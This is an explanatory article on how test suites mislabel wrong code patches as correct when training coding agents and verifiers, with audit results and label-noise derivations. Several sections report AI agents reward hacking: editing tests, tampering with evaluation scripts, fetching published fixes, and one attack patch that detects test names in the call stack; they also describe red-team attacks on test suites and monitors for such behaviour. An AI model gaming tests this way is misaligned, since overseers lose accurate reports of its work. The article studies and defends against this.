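# How wrong patches that pass weak tests affect the training of code verifiers and coding agents

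## How a test result becomes a training label

A coding agent is a language model that can read a project's files, run commands and edit code. It finishes a task by submitting a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. Developers train these agents on thousands of small repair tasks taken from real projects. Automated tests, not people, check each patch, and if every test passes, the training system records the patch as correct. But tests check only part of what a program does, so a wrong patch can pass them all and enter training labelled as correct. Agents learn from these labels, as do verifiers, which are models trained to score patches.

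### The parts of a task

Most tasks come from GitHub, where open-source projects keep their code and discuss changes to it. A user files an issue, a report of a bug or a missing feature. A developer responds with a pull request, a set of proposed changes that usually includes a fix and some tests for it, and the project merges the changes. To make a task, the builders of a collection separate the fix from the tests. The agent receives the issue and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix. The developer's fix becomes the reference solution, called the gold patch, and the tests become hidden tests that the agent never sees.

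Some of the hidden tests, called fail-to-pass tests, fail on the old code and must pass once the bug is fixed. The rest, called pass-to-pass tests, already pass on the old code and must keep passing, so that a patch cannot fix the bug by breaking something else they cover. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audit SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 such tasks, and write the label as a reward: R(p) = 1 if all tests of both kinds pass with patch p applied, and R(p) = 0 otherwise.

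Some collections don't use pull requests. *R2E-Gym* (2025) builds more than 8,100 problems from commits (single recorded changes to the code). It derives each task description from the change and generates tests when it finds no existing ones. Test results become labels in the same way as in collections that use pull requests.

One ordinary task is pandas-dev/pandas-50796. pandas is a Python library for tables of data, and its `to_dict` method turns a table or a single column into a dictionary, Python's standard mapping from keys to values. Missing entries used to come out as `NA`, the library's own marker, where a Python programmer would expect `None`. The release notes for pandas 2.0.0 list this as a bug. In a comment on jorisvandenbossche's *API* (2019), a GitHub issue about such conversions, a project member names pull request 50796 as the change that made `to_dict` return `None` for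 a column. The agent's job is therefore roughly to make `to_dict` return `None` instead of `NA`.

The same method takes an optional argument, `into=`, that sets the type of mapping it returns. The pandas documentation shows a column converted to a `dict` by default and to an `OrderedDict`, a variant of the dictionary, with `into=OrderedDict`. This feature is separate from the `NA` bug, but anyone who rewrites the conversion has to keep it working.

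### What the admission check tries

Before adding a task to a collection, the collection's builders check that the task's tests work. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the routine. A pipeline splits the merged change into a fix patch and a test patch, and restores the repository to its state before the fix. It adds only the tests and runs them, and they must fail. It then applies the fix and runs them again, and they must pass. If either result is wrong, an agent revises the test script until both are right.

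For the pandas task, this means running the tests on two versions of `to_dict`, the old one that returns `NA` and the developers' own fix. The tests should fail on the old version, which shows that they detect the bug, and pass on the fix, which shows that a patch can earn the reward.

But unfixed code and the finished fix are about the easiest two cases to tell apart in a very large space of possible patches. An agent's wrong patches often lie between them. They change the right method and repair the reported case but get something else wrong. Nobody runs the tests on such patches before admitting the task, because a pull request supplies only a correct patch. Someone would have to write the wrong patches and show that they are wrong.

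### False passes and false rejections

Whether a label is right depends on what counts as a correct patch. Zhang and colleagues call a patch correct if it resolves the problem as the issue describes it and breaks no existing behaviour. A *false pass* is a wrong patch that passes the hidden tests, and a *false rejection* is a correct patch that fails them. Papers usually use the statistical terms false positive and false negative for these errors.

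Zhang and colleagues found a false pass on the pandas task after letting Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, attempt it eight times. One of the model's patches passes every hidden test but ignores `into=`, so the caller's choice of mapping type no longer has its proper effect. The researchers confirmed the error with a short script that gives the same output on the original code and the gold patch, but a different output on the agent's patch. The agent had therefore broken a working feature that the developers' fix preserved. No hidden test exercises `into=` in a way that would reveal the damage. Six distinct patches from the model's attempts pass, and five of them are wrong. That rate is unusually high, but about a quarter of the passing patches in the whole audit were also wrong.

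Tests can also reject patches that do what was requested, as happened with a task in the collection from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. The issue is a request to make one function, which lists accounts, return its results page by page. A hidden test also requires paging from a second function, which the issue never mentions. During training, 30 of 40 attempts made the requested change, failed only the test of the second function, and received no reward. The only attempt that changed the second function was also the only one rewarded.

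Faults in the test setup can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, which presents 500 human-screened tasks for evaluating agents, notes that a badly configured environment can make tests fail regardless of the patch.

Both errors are less surprising given that developers wrote the tests to catch later breakage in their own implementation, not to grade other people's patches. A test that requires the exact wording of a warning serves that purpose well, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it gives a wrong reward label if the issue never specified the wording. A failure should still count against an agent that could have worked out the required detail, such as a naming convention, from the repository.

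### Three routes into a model

The simplest use of the label is as a filter. Developers let a model attempt many tasks, keep the trajectories (the full records of the agent's steps) whose final patch passed, and discard the rest. They then train a model to reproduce the trajectories they kept, which is called supervised fine-tuning. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) reports agents trained on up to 491 trajectories, with performance still rising at that number. If developers keep the trajectory for the patch that ignores `into=`, the model learns to imitate it just as it would a correct one.

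A verifier trains on failed trajectories as well as successful ones. Each sampled trajectory is labeled 1 or 0, and the verifier learns to predict that label from the issue and the agent's work. The agent can then make several attempts at a new task, and the trained verifier picks the one with the highest score. The SWE-Gym paper combined its fine-tuned agents with verifiers in this way and reached 32.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a record for openly available models in 2024. A verifier can also provide rewards in place of the tests. In verifier training, the pandas patch becomes an example of correct work.

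In reinforcement learning, the model under training (the policy) writes the patches itself, and the label becomes its reward. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the method compares each attempt's reward with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, r̄ is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_i is the advantage of attempt i. Training makes the steps of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero.

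Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the `to_dict` bug and the tests label all eight correctly. Two patches return `None` and respect `into=`, so they receive a reward of 1. The other six leave something broken and receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct patch then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to zero. If only one of the eight patches were correct, its advantage would be higher, at about +2.65. Some variants of GRPO, including the one Zhang and colleagues used, don't divide by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages for the original eight attempts +0.75 and −0.25.

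If all eight attempts at a task earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. The training signal therefore depends on which attempts pass and which fail, and a false pass receives the same reward of 1 as a correct patch. Nobody checks these labels one by one. A training run in the Zhang study took 80 steps of 16 tasks with eight attempts each, or 10,240 graded attempts.

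A reward can also give partial credit. *CodeLift* (2026) groups a task's tests by the behaviour they check and gives each group a weight. In one of its examples, another pandas issue, patch A passes seven of nine tests and patch B passes six. Both earn 0 under the all-or-nothing rule, and A ranks higher on simple pass rate. But three of the tests A passes check the same warning in three classes, while B gets two separate behaviours right. Grouping the tests gives the warning a weight of 0.375 and B's two behaviours weights of 0.375 and 0.25, so B ranks higher. Grouping would not have caught the patch that ignores `into=`, because that patch passes every test and weights can only be given to behaviours that the tests check.

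### Omission and exploitation

The `into=` patch shows no sign of a trick. The model seems to have fixed the reported bug and overlooked a neighboring feature. In other false passes by omission, the repair itself is incomplete. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Django, a framework for building websites. The fix concerned a safeguard that raises an error when certain code runs inside an event loop, which Python uses to manage many operations at once. According to the paper, the agent's patch passed even though it didn't handle the case where no event loop exists or check that the loop was running. Three of the paper's authors reached such verdicts by reading each patch against the gold patch, which is weaker evidence than an executed counterexample.

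Researchers in automatic program repair encountered the same problem years before it arose with language models. Their tools searched for code edits until a test suite passed, and they called the resulting patches "plausible" because many of them were incorrect.

An agent can also pass the tests without working out a fix, by editing the tests, altering the script that runs them, or looking up the published fix. *The Verification Horizon* treats such reward hacking as a special case of the false positive in which the agent actively exploits a leak, whereas ordinary false positives arise passively from gaps in the tests. Tampering that gets a broken patch past the tests does produce a false pass. An agent that downloads and submits the gold patch has also cheated, but its patch is correct, so the pass is not false by the definition above. The fault is in the trajectory, and rewarding it teaches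 the policy to search for answers.

The Qwen Team used an automated reviewer to look for such behaviour in one of its models' training trajectories, in an environment already hardened against the known leaks. The model retrieved solution artifacts in about 4% of trajectories, and those passed 72% of the time, against 60% overall. It tampered with the evaluation machinery in about 8%, and those passed 41% of the time. These are correlations, and the low pass rate for tampering may well arise because agents tamper when they are already stuck. The reviewer also flagged 30% of trajectories for overfitting to the visible tests, but it is not always clear whether an agent that does this is gaming the tests or simply stopping once they pass.

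The distinction matters mostly for detection. Exploitation tends to leave traces in the trajectory that a monitor can look for, such as a network request or an edit to a test file. The Qwen Team reports that the share of benchmark tasks resolved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% with behaviour monitoring and a task-quality filter in place. In the `into=` case, such a monitor has no exploit to detect, and the steps can look like ordinary debugging. Finding the error takes a test that calls `to_dict` with `into=`, or a reviewer who thinks to try it.

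## Measuring how many passing patches are wrong

Published audits differ widely on how common wrong passing patches are, with figures from about 1% to 58%. Some of this variation reflects real differences between the task collections and between the models that attempt them. But much of it arises because the audits measure three different quantities with similar names.

### Rate, share and task count

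The *false-pass rate* is the share of wrong patches that pass the hidden tests. The *false-pass share* is the share of passing patches that are wrong. The third quantity is the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong patch.

Suppose a model writes 100 patches. Forty are correct and pass the tests, and 14 of the 60 wrong ones also pass. The false-pass rate is 14/60, or about 23%, and the false-pass share is 14/54, or about 26%. Suppose a better model attempts the same tasks with the same tests and gets 80 patches right. If 23% of wrong patches still pass, four or five of its 20 wrong ones will, and the false-pass share drops to about 5.5%. With the same tests and false-pass rate, a weak model with only ten correct patches would have 21 false passes, and 68% of its passing patches would be wrong.

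In general, let c be the share of patches that are correct, f the false-pass rate, and r the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Then

$$\text{false-pass share} = \frac{f(1-c)}{(1-r)c + f(1-c)}$$

False rejections remove correct patches from the pool of passes, which raises the share that are wrong. If the tests rejected ten of the first model's 40 correct patches, 14 of its 44 passes would be wrong, or 32%. Such rejections are common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are broken, some because their tests are too strict. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI audit that found overly strict tests in most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail.

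The task count can change while the rate and the share stay the same. If the first model's 100 patches are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, the 14 false passes could all fall on two tasks or spread over all ten, so anywhere from 20% to 100% of the tasks could have a wrong patch that passes. The count also grows with the number of attempts, because one such patch is enough for a task to be counted.

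The false-pass share is the proportion of positive labels that are false, so anyone who filters trajectories or trains a verifier needs it. The false-pass rate measures how often wrong patches pass the tests, whoever produced them. The task count is mainly useful for deciding which tests to repair.

### Running all the developers' tests

SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified run only the test files that the original pull request changed. A project usually has many others, and running them takes little effort. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran them on the 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They counted a patch as wrong if any test passed with the gold patch but failed with the agent's. They reran those tests 20 times on the gold patch to exclude tests that fail at random, and they ignored tests of coding style.

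On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed developer-written tests. One of them changed how Django encodes session data in an older format and failed a test of the function that decodes that data. Such failures are about the strongest evidence available that a patch is wrong, because the developers themselves specified the behaviour it broke. But the method finds only errors that developers thought to test for. When Wang and colleagues later identified 22 wrong patches by hand, 11 of them had passed every developer test.

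### Comparing behaviour with the gold patch

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same input and looks for different results, so it needs no existing test. Wang and colleagues built a differential testing tool, PatchDiff, which first traces the developers' tests to find functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the patched code. For up to ten of these functions, PatchDiff gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times on both versions and keeps those that pass every time on one and fail on the other.

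PatchDiff found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. One of these patches, for the symbolic mathematics library SymPy, is clearly wrong. The original bug was that creating a point with evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were real. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, which removes the reported error but also allows points with imaginary coordinates. The gold patch repairs the check and still rejects those points.

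Many differences are much harder to judge. Wang and colleagues read 77 of the differing patches against the issue, the repository and the test results. They called 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. A typical undecided case comes from Matplotlib, a plotting library, where saving a figure with Python's `pickle` module failed. The agent's patch leaves out the figure's canvas when saving, so the canvas is empty after loading, whereas with the gold patch it is still available. The only request in the issue is that saving should work, so the issue doesn't settle which behaviour is right.

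A patch can also differ from the gold patch and still be correct if the test uses an input for which the program has no specified behavior, or if the gold patch includes a change unrelated to the issue. The gold patch is one acceptable solution, and it reflects many small choices that the issue doesn't cover.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong. They applied the rate in their sample, 22 wrong patches out of 77, to all the differing patches, then added 23 patches that only the developers' tests had caught. The same arithmetic would give about 31% if every undecided patch were wrong, so the undecided cases affect the result more than any sampling error does.

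Zhang and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by also running the code from before the fix. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each label a passing patch without seeing the gold patch or the tests. If they call it incorrect, they also write scripts that should show the error. A patch counts as a false pass only if both models call it incorrect and, as with the `into=` patch, a script shows that the old code and the gold patch agree with each other but not with the agent's patch. The method cannot find incomplete fixes, because the old code and the gold patch are supposed to differ on any input that triggers the reported bug.

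The audit covers 1,854 distinct passing patches by Qwen3.5-9B, on SWE-Gym tasks that remained after a search for overly strict tests. By this rule, 484 patches (26.1%) are false passes. Another 37.3% are undetermined, and both models called the rest correct. Both models called 172 of the undetermined patches incorrect, but no script confirmed an error in them. Counting these as false passes would raise the false-pass share to 35%.

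A small human check suggests that the rule is less conservative than it looks. Two of the paper's authors judged 15 of the false passes without knowing the verdicts. One judged ten incorrect, and the other 12. If the whole audit had that error rate, the confirmed share would be nearer 17–21%, but 15 patches are too few to justify correcting the figure. Each author also judged one patch incorrect among 15 that both models had called correct.

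The share of tasks with a false passing patch can be much higher than the share of passing patches that are false. In the same audit, about a quarter of the passing patches are false, but 224 of the 432 tasks with any passing patch (52%) have at least one false one.

### Checking released training data

SWE-Gym's audit used new patches generated by a model, while *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined patches that developers had already used for training. The main set comes from SWE-smith, a collection made by inserting bugs into working code, so the gold patch removes the inserted bug. SWE-smith's release includes 5,016 trajectories used to train the agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers kept each trajectory because its patch passed the tests.

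Rajan discarded patches identical to the gold patch and took one of the others per task from 12 repositories. For each, a model wrote a script that calls the changed code on several inputs and marks which of them the issue describes. The comparison reached a result for 873 patches:

- 60.7% behaved differently from the gold patch on some input.
- 19.4% did so on a case that the issue describes.
- 6.9% were wrong in the judgement of Claude Opus 5.5, which reviewed only the 19.4%.

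Most of the other differences on issue cases were harmless, such as a different order or format. In 15 of them, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did. With one of the wrong patches, a login endpoint no longer requires an encrypted connection, and with another, a registry loads only 400 of 589 entries. A second model, which did not see the first model's verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 patches were wrong and judged another 32 to be wrong. The share of patches counted as wrong is 6.4% if both models must judge a patch wrong and 10.5% if one is enough. No person labelled any of these patches.

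Rajan treats the 19.4% as an upper bound, but it covers only errors on cases that the issue describes. Another 41% of the patches differ from the gold patch on other cases, and nobody reviewed those. The `into=` patch would probably have been among them, since the feature it breaks is separate from the reported bug. The two audits therefore look for largely different errors. Zhang and colleagues find broken features in SWE-Gym but miss incomplete fixes. Rajan can find those, but misses damage to features that the issue never mentions.

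Rajan applied the same procedure to 485 patches from five repositories in R2E-Gym's released trajectories. Of these, 16.7% differed from the gold patch on a case from the issue, and the reviewing model judged 5.4% wrong. One of the wrong patches sets a cookie for every subdomain even when the caller has switched that off. Another 59% differed only on cases outside the issue, a larger share than in SWE-smith. Rajan attributes this to R2E-Gym's gold patches, which are real commits for features that can be implemented in many valid ways, whereas SWE-smith's only undo a small injected bug. In a third set, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, nine of 384 patches (2.3%) were wrong.

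### Writing stronger tests

A test added to the suite applies to every later patch, so it can check thousands of them, while a script that shows that one patch is wrong settles only that case. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages.

In the first stage, a model writes tests from the issue, the gold patch and the existing tests. It loosens any that depend on details of the gold patch, such as an exact error message. The system then finds the lines that affect the patched lines or depend on them, and requests tests that run any of these not yet covered. In the second stage, a model writes *mutants*, variants of the gold patch with a subtle fault that still pass the original tests. Three model votes decide whether each mutant behaves differently from the gold patch. The system adds tests that reject the faulty mutants and loosens tests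 that reject equivalent ones.

The first stage exposed wrong patches on 198 of 500 tasks, only eight more than the initial generated tests. Adding the mutants raised this to 251. Running a line of code evidently helps little if no test checks the result, and the test writer can see from a concrete wrong patch what to check. UTBoost, an earlier system that generated tests without such targets, exposed wrong patches on ten tasks.

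Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed. For example, one Django task requires moving the PostgreSQL password into an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the gold patch converts the password to a string. Twenty-five patches omit this conversion and fail on non-string passwords, such as integers. They passed the original tests because those tests use only string passwords.

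A stronger suite can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests enforced behaviour specific to the gold patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%, and the number of affected tasks to 206. Almost a quarter of the rejections therefore come from tasks where the first version of the new tests was unfair, which is a reason to prefer the lower figure.

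To learn what kinds of error the tests catch, two of the authors classified 100 rejected patches. The slides that Yu and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, give these results:

| Kind of error | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 46% | the patch works on the usual cases and fails on others |
| Incomplete fix | 29% | the main case works, but related calls or branches do not |
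| Type mismatch | 13% | the patch confuses strings, integers and `None` |
| Boundary violation | 12% | the patch mishandles empty input or is off by one |

An earlier version of the paper put incomplete fixes at 35% and logic errors at 47%, so the proportions depend on who sorts the patches and how. The four kinds also do not cover correct patches that a test wrongly rejected. Wang and colleagues, who did allow for doubt, were undecided on about two thirds of their sample. Still, incomplete fixes appear in both samples, and an audit that counts only broken features would miss them.

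### Attacking the tests

In the most aggressive procedure, a model deliberately writes wrong patches and tries to get them past the tests. This measures the share of tasks with test suites that a wrong patch can pass.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, made the largest such measurement, covering 17,861 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. Every task had passed the usual admission check. An agent read the issue, the tests and the gold patch, then wrote wrong patches that a competent programmer might produce from the issue alone. The agent graded these patches with the program that computes the training reward. On 5,351 tasks (30.0%), a wrong patch received full reward.

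One of these tasks concerns Pillow, an image library whose function for inverting colours failed on black-and-white images. The only test that counts towards the reward calls the function without checking what it returns, so a patch that returns the image unchanged passes. In another task, the issue asks for a class to be renamed, but a one-line patch that adds the new name as an alias passes.

The loose share was 21.8% in SWE-rebench V2, 28.1% in R2E-Gym and 35.5% in Scale-SWE. In Scale-SWE, a model writes the issue from the tests, so the issue mentions whatever the tests check. Writing the issue this way does not make the tests any more likely to reject a patch that ignores it.

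Liu and colleagues executed the patches, but relied on the same model that wrote them to label them wrong. When they later used that model to strengthen the 5,351 suites, it reclassified 281 as not weak. On the other hand, a failed attack proves little, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

Rajan measured how much the share of hackable tasks depends on the model attacking them. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a model could read the issue and the fail-to-pass tests, along with up to 30 lines from the start of the gold patch. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. A task counted as hackable if its tests accepted one of these patches and that patch behaved differently from the gold patch. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks, or 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs with the same prompt. Claude Sonnet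 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% without the lines from the gold patch, which a model in training would not have.

Some of the attacks are blatant. One patch searches the call stack for the names of two tests and behaves differently when called from them. Others are milder and may not be errors, since a patch can differ from the gold patch and still be correct. Counting only differences on inputs stated in the issue lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

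Some attacks that pass the tests are correct fixes. In the June 2026 version of the audit, Rajan reported that 14 of 49 tasks were hackable, or 28.6%, a figure that later papers still quote. On three of the 14, the only passing "exploits" were the gold fix, in one case with `return None` written in place of `return`. The November version no longer counts these three as hackable, which lowers the rate to 22.4%. The mistake is easy to make when the fix is short. Without seeing the gold patch, Sonnet 5.5 reproduced it in 28 of its 91 passing attacks.

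### Why the figures differ

| Audit | What it examined | What counts as wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 passing patches, SWE-bench Verified | fails a developer test that the gold patch passes | 7.8% of patches |
| Wang and colleagues | the same patches | estimate from reading 77 differing patches | 11.0% of patches |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 passing patches, SWE-bench Verified | fails a strengthened test | 15.2–19.8% of patches |
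| Zhang and colleagues | 1,854 passing patches, SWE-Gym | breaks a feature that the gold patch preserves | 26.1% of patches |
| Rajan | 873 passing patches, SWE-smith | a model judges it wrong on a case from the issue | 6.9% of patches |
| Rajan | 485 passing patches, R2E-Gym | as for SWE-smith | 5.4% of patches |
| Liu and colleagues | 17,861 tasks, three collections | accepts a deliberately wrong patch | 30.0% of tasks |
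| Rajan | 49 tasks, SWE-bench Verified | accepts an attack that differs from the gold patch | 22.4% or 57.8% of tasks |

The last two rows count tasks, which gives little information about how many labels in a training set are false. An agent that honestly tries to fix the bug may never write the patch that an attacker finds. It may also get a wrong patch past tests that the attacker failed to beat. On DeepSWE 1.1, another benchmark, Rajan's attacks succeeded on nine of 112 tasks. After setting aside tasks already fixed or excluded, Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from leading models on the remaining 103 tasks and found 12 wrong ones across eight tasks.

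In audits that count patches, the share found wrong probably depends most on the definition of "wrong". In the SWE-smith audit, 60.7%, 19.4% or 6.9% of the 873 patches are wrong, depending on whether one counts any difference, a difference on a case from the issue, or a judged error. How an audit treats doubtful cases matters almost as much. Wang and colleagues leave their undecided patches out of the 11.0%, and Zhang and colleagues do the same with more than a third of theirs. Yu and colleagues have no undecided category, because each patch either passes or fails the new tests.

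The two studies also took their patches from different sources. Zhang and colleagues sampled a nine-billion-parameter model whose attempts pass about half the time, whereas Yu and colleagues took patches from the top of a leaderboard. By the formula above, a larger share of the weaker model's passing patches should be wrong, even if the tests were equally good.

Audits of the same benchmark can disagree widely. Rajan found 12 wrong patches on DeepSWE, a rate of 0.9%. TestJack, which writes tests for each passing run and keeps those that the reference patch passes, refutes 43.5% of passing runs there. The two audits used different runs and models, and Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it differed on a stated requirement and three model reviews called it wrong. A filter that strict will miss many real errors. Some of TestJack's refutations may be unfair, because a test that the reference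 patch passes can still check for something the task didn't require.

These audits examine only patches that passed, so none of them reports a false-pass rate for ordinary attempts, meaning the share of wrong patches that pass. The SWE-Gym figures allow a rough estimate. About 50 of every 100 attempts by the base model pass, and if 26% of those are wrong, 13 wrong patches pass. If all 50 failures are also wrong, which is plausible because the audit had removed tasks with overly strict tests, then 13 of 63 wrong patches pass, or about 21%.

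The average pass rate of 21% for wrong patches cannot hold for every task. If it did, only about 4% of passing patches would be wrong on a task where seven of eight attempts pass. Zhang and colleagues found that between 19% and 36% of passing patches were wrong at every level of difficulty. To reach even 19% on such a task, more than half of the wrong patches must pass, so some tasks probably look easy because their tests are weak. Rajan's data offer limited support for this. Across 134 public submissions, agents pass the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked about 29 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same human-rated difficulty. Most of that gap reflects whether the attacker could pass a task at all, but a modest effect remains when Rajan pools three attack runs (p = 0.014).

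## How a verifier learns to accept incomplete patches

The harm that false passes do to a verifier depends largely on how they are distributed across patches. Random errors mostly shift the verifier's scores, but if the errors are concentrated on one kind of patch, such as a fix that handles only the reported case, the verifier can learn to rank that kind highest.

### From trajectories to a score

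Most later verifiers follow the recipe in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. The researchers collected trajectories on SWE-Gym tasks from Claude and GPT models and from a 32-billion-parameter agent they had already fine-tuned. They kept trajectories of up to 32,000 tokens. Of these, 443 from the Claude and GPT models and 875 from the fine-tuned agent passed the hidden tests. The researchers then matched each group's passing trajectories with an equal number of failing ones from the same group, which made 2,636 examples in all.

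During training, Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct reads the issue, the agent's steps and the patch, and learns to answer with a single token, YES if the tests passed or NO if they failed. The test result is the only definition of "correct" it receives.

When the verifier scores a new attempt, it does not simply print one of the two answers. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the score compares two of them:

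$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.75. *R2E-Gym* uses the same method with a 14-billion-parameter model.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) applied the recipe on a much larger scale in *SWE-RM*. They ran three models on tasks from SWE-Gym, SWE-smith, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench, and gathered more than 400,000 trajectories. About 100,000 were usable, and these cover about 170 repositories, compared with 11 for the SWE-Gym verifier. The new verifier can also read 256,000 tokens, which matters because only 12.5% of the trajectories in the evaluation would have fitted into 32,000.

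Shum and colleagues name only fail-to-pass tests as the source of the labels. If they did not use pass-to-pass tests, a patch that breaks a working feature could be labelled a positive example even when an existing test detects the damage. They also removed every task that no trajectory solved, because such tasks often have unfair tests or vague descriptions. This step removes many false rejections but hardly any false passes, since a task with weak tests probably has many passing trajectories.

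### Quantity, ratio and source

Shum and colleagues evaluated their verifiers on attempts at SWE-bench Verified by two coding models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. They used 16,000 attempts from each model, 32 per task. A verifier's AUC is the chance that it scores a random passing attempt higher than a random failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. They also measured calibration error, which is the average gap between the scores and the share of attempts that pass, and how often the highest-scoring of a task's 32 attempts passes.

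More training data helped on all of these. The calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 training examples to about 0.07 with 100,000. Verifiers got better at selecting the best attempt up to about 25,000 examples, and improved only slightly after that. Those trained on fewer than 5,000 could select worse when they had more attempts to choose from. Shum and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar trajectories, which become more likely as the number of attempts grows. Because the verifier selects the attempt with the highest score, a single wrong attempt with a very high score is enough to make it choose wrongly.

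They then held the amount of data fixed and varied the ratio of passing to failing examples:

| Passing to failing | AUC, Flash | Calibration error, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.541 |

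The ratio hardly affects AUC but strongly affects calibration. Much of the effect on calibration is expected, because a verifier trained on eight failures for every success learns that success is rare, while 67% of Max's attempts pass. This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because 2:1 gives better calibration than 1:1 even on Flash, where about half of the attempts pass. Shum and colleagues chose 2:1 for their later experiments.

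Training on SWE-rebench alone gave the highest AUC of any single source on Flash's attempts, at 0.814, compared with 0.781 for SWE-smith and 0.776 for SWE-Gym. Shum and colleagues suggest that SWE-rebench may have the best data. But the collections differ in their repositories and in how their builders made the tasks, and the AUC measures agreement with a different set of tests, so the comparison doesn't indicate which collection has the fewest false passes. Mixing trajectories from different models also helped, as it had for the SWE-Gym verifier.

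### What the best-fitting verifier predicts

All these experiments change the examples and leave the labelling rule alone. The effect of the rule itself follows from a short derivation.

Take all the patches that look alike to the verifier, and let q be the share of them with the label YES. If the verifier gives each of them the score s, its average training loss is

$$-q\log s - (1-q)\log(1-s)$$

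This is smallest when s = q. The best-fitting verifier's score is therefore the chance that a patch of that kind passes the tests.

A patch can pass because it is correct and the tests accept it, or because it is wrong and the tests miss the error. Let f and r be the false-pass and false-rejection rates for that kind of patch alone. Then

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{correct})(1-r) + P(\text{wrong})f$$

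The probabilities describe a group of patches that the verifier can't tell apart, because any one patch is either right or wrong and normally gets the same test result every time. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the same formula for any yes-or-no label whose error rates vary by input.

Suppose first that f and r are the same for every kind of patch. The formula becomes a straight line:

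$$P(\text{pass}) = f + (1-f-r)\,P(\text{correct})$$

If f and r sum to less than 1, the line slopes upwards, so a patch that is more likely to be correct still gets a higher score. But with r = 0 and f = 0.21, the rough estimate for SWE-Gym above, a patch with no chance of being correct scores 0.21 and one with an even chance scores about 0.61. Accepting every patch that scores above 0.5 would therefore include some with only a 37% chance of being correct.

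According to Menon and colleagues, Natarajan and others showed in 2013 that a classifier trained with a suitably weighted loss can learn the right classification from labels with constant error rates. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) gives a similar result for ranking, where maximizing AUC on such labels is consistent with maximizing it on clean ones.

More data can overcome constant errors. At f = 0.21, the gap between the pass rates of correct and wrong patches shrinks to 79% of its full size, so detecting it takes roughly 1.6 times as many examples (1/0.79²).

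### When the ranking reverses

A test suite's error rate depends on the kind of patch it is testing. A patch that leaves the reported bug in place will nearly always fail, because the fail-to-pass tests exist to detect that bug, so f is near zero for these patches. A patch that repairs only the reported case passes whenever the tests check nothing else, so f can be near one for incomplete fixes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of training on short programs, describes natural false passes as "per-task and persistent", unlike the random errors in many noise experiments, which change from attempt to attempt.

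Consider two attempts at the same issue, with r = 0 for simplicity. Patch A tries to solve the general problem. Patches like it are correct 60% of the time, and the tests pass a tenth of the wrong ones. Patch B handles only the reported case. That is sometimes all the issue requires, so patches like it are correct 20% of the time, but the tests pass 80% of the wrong ones. The best-fitting verifier gives them these scores:

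- **Patch A:** 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64
- **Patch B:** 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84

The verifier ranks B higher, although A is three times as likely to be correct. The ranking is accurate as a prediction of test results, because patches like B pass more often.

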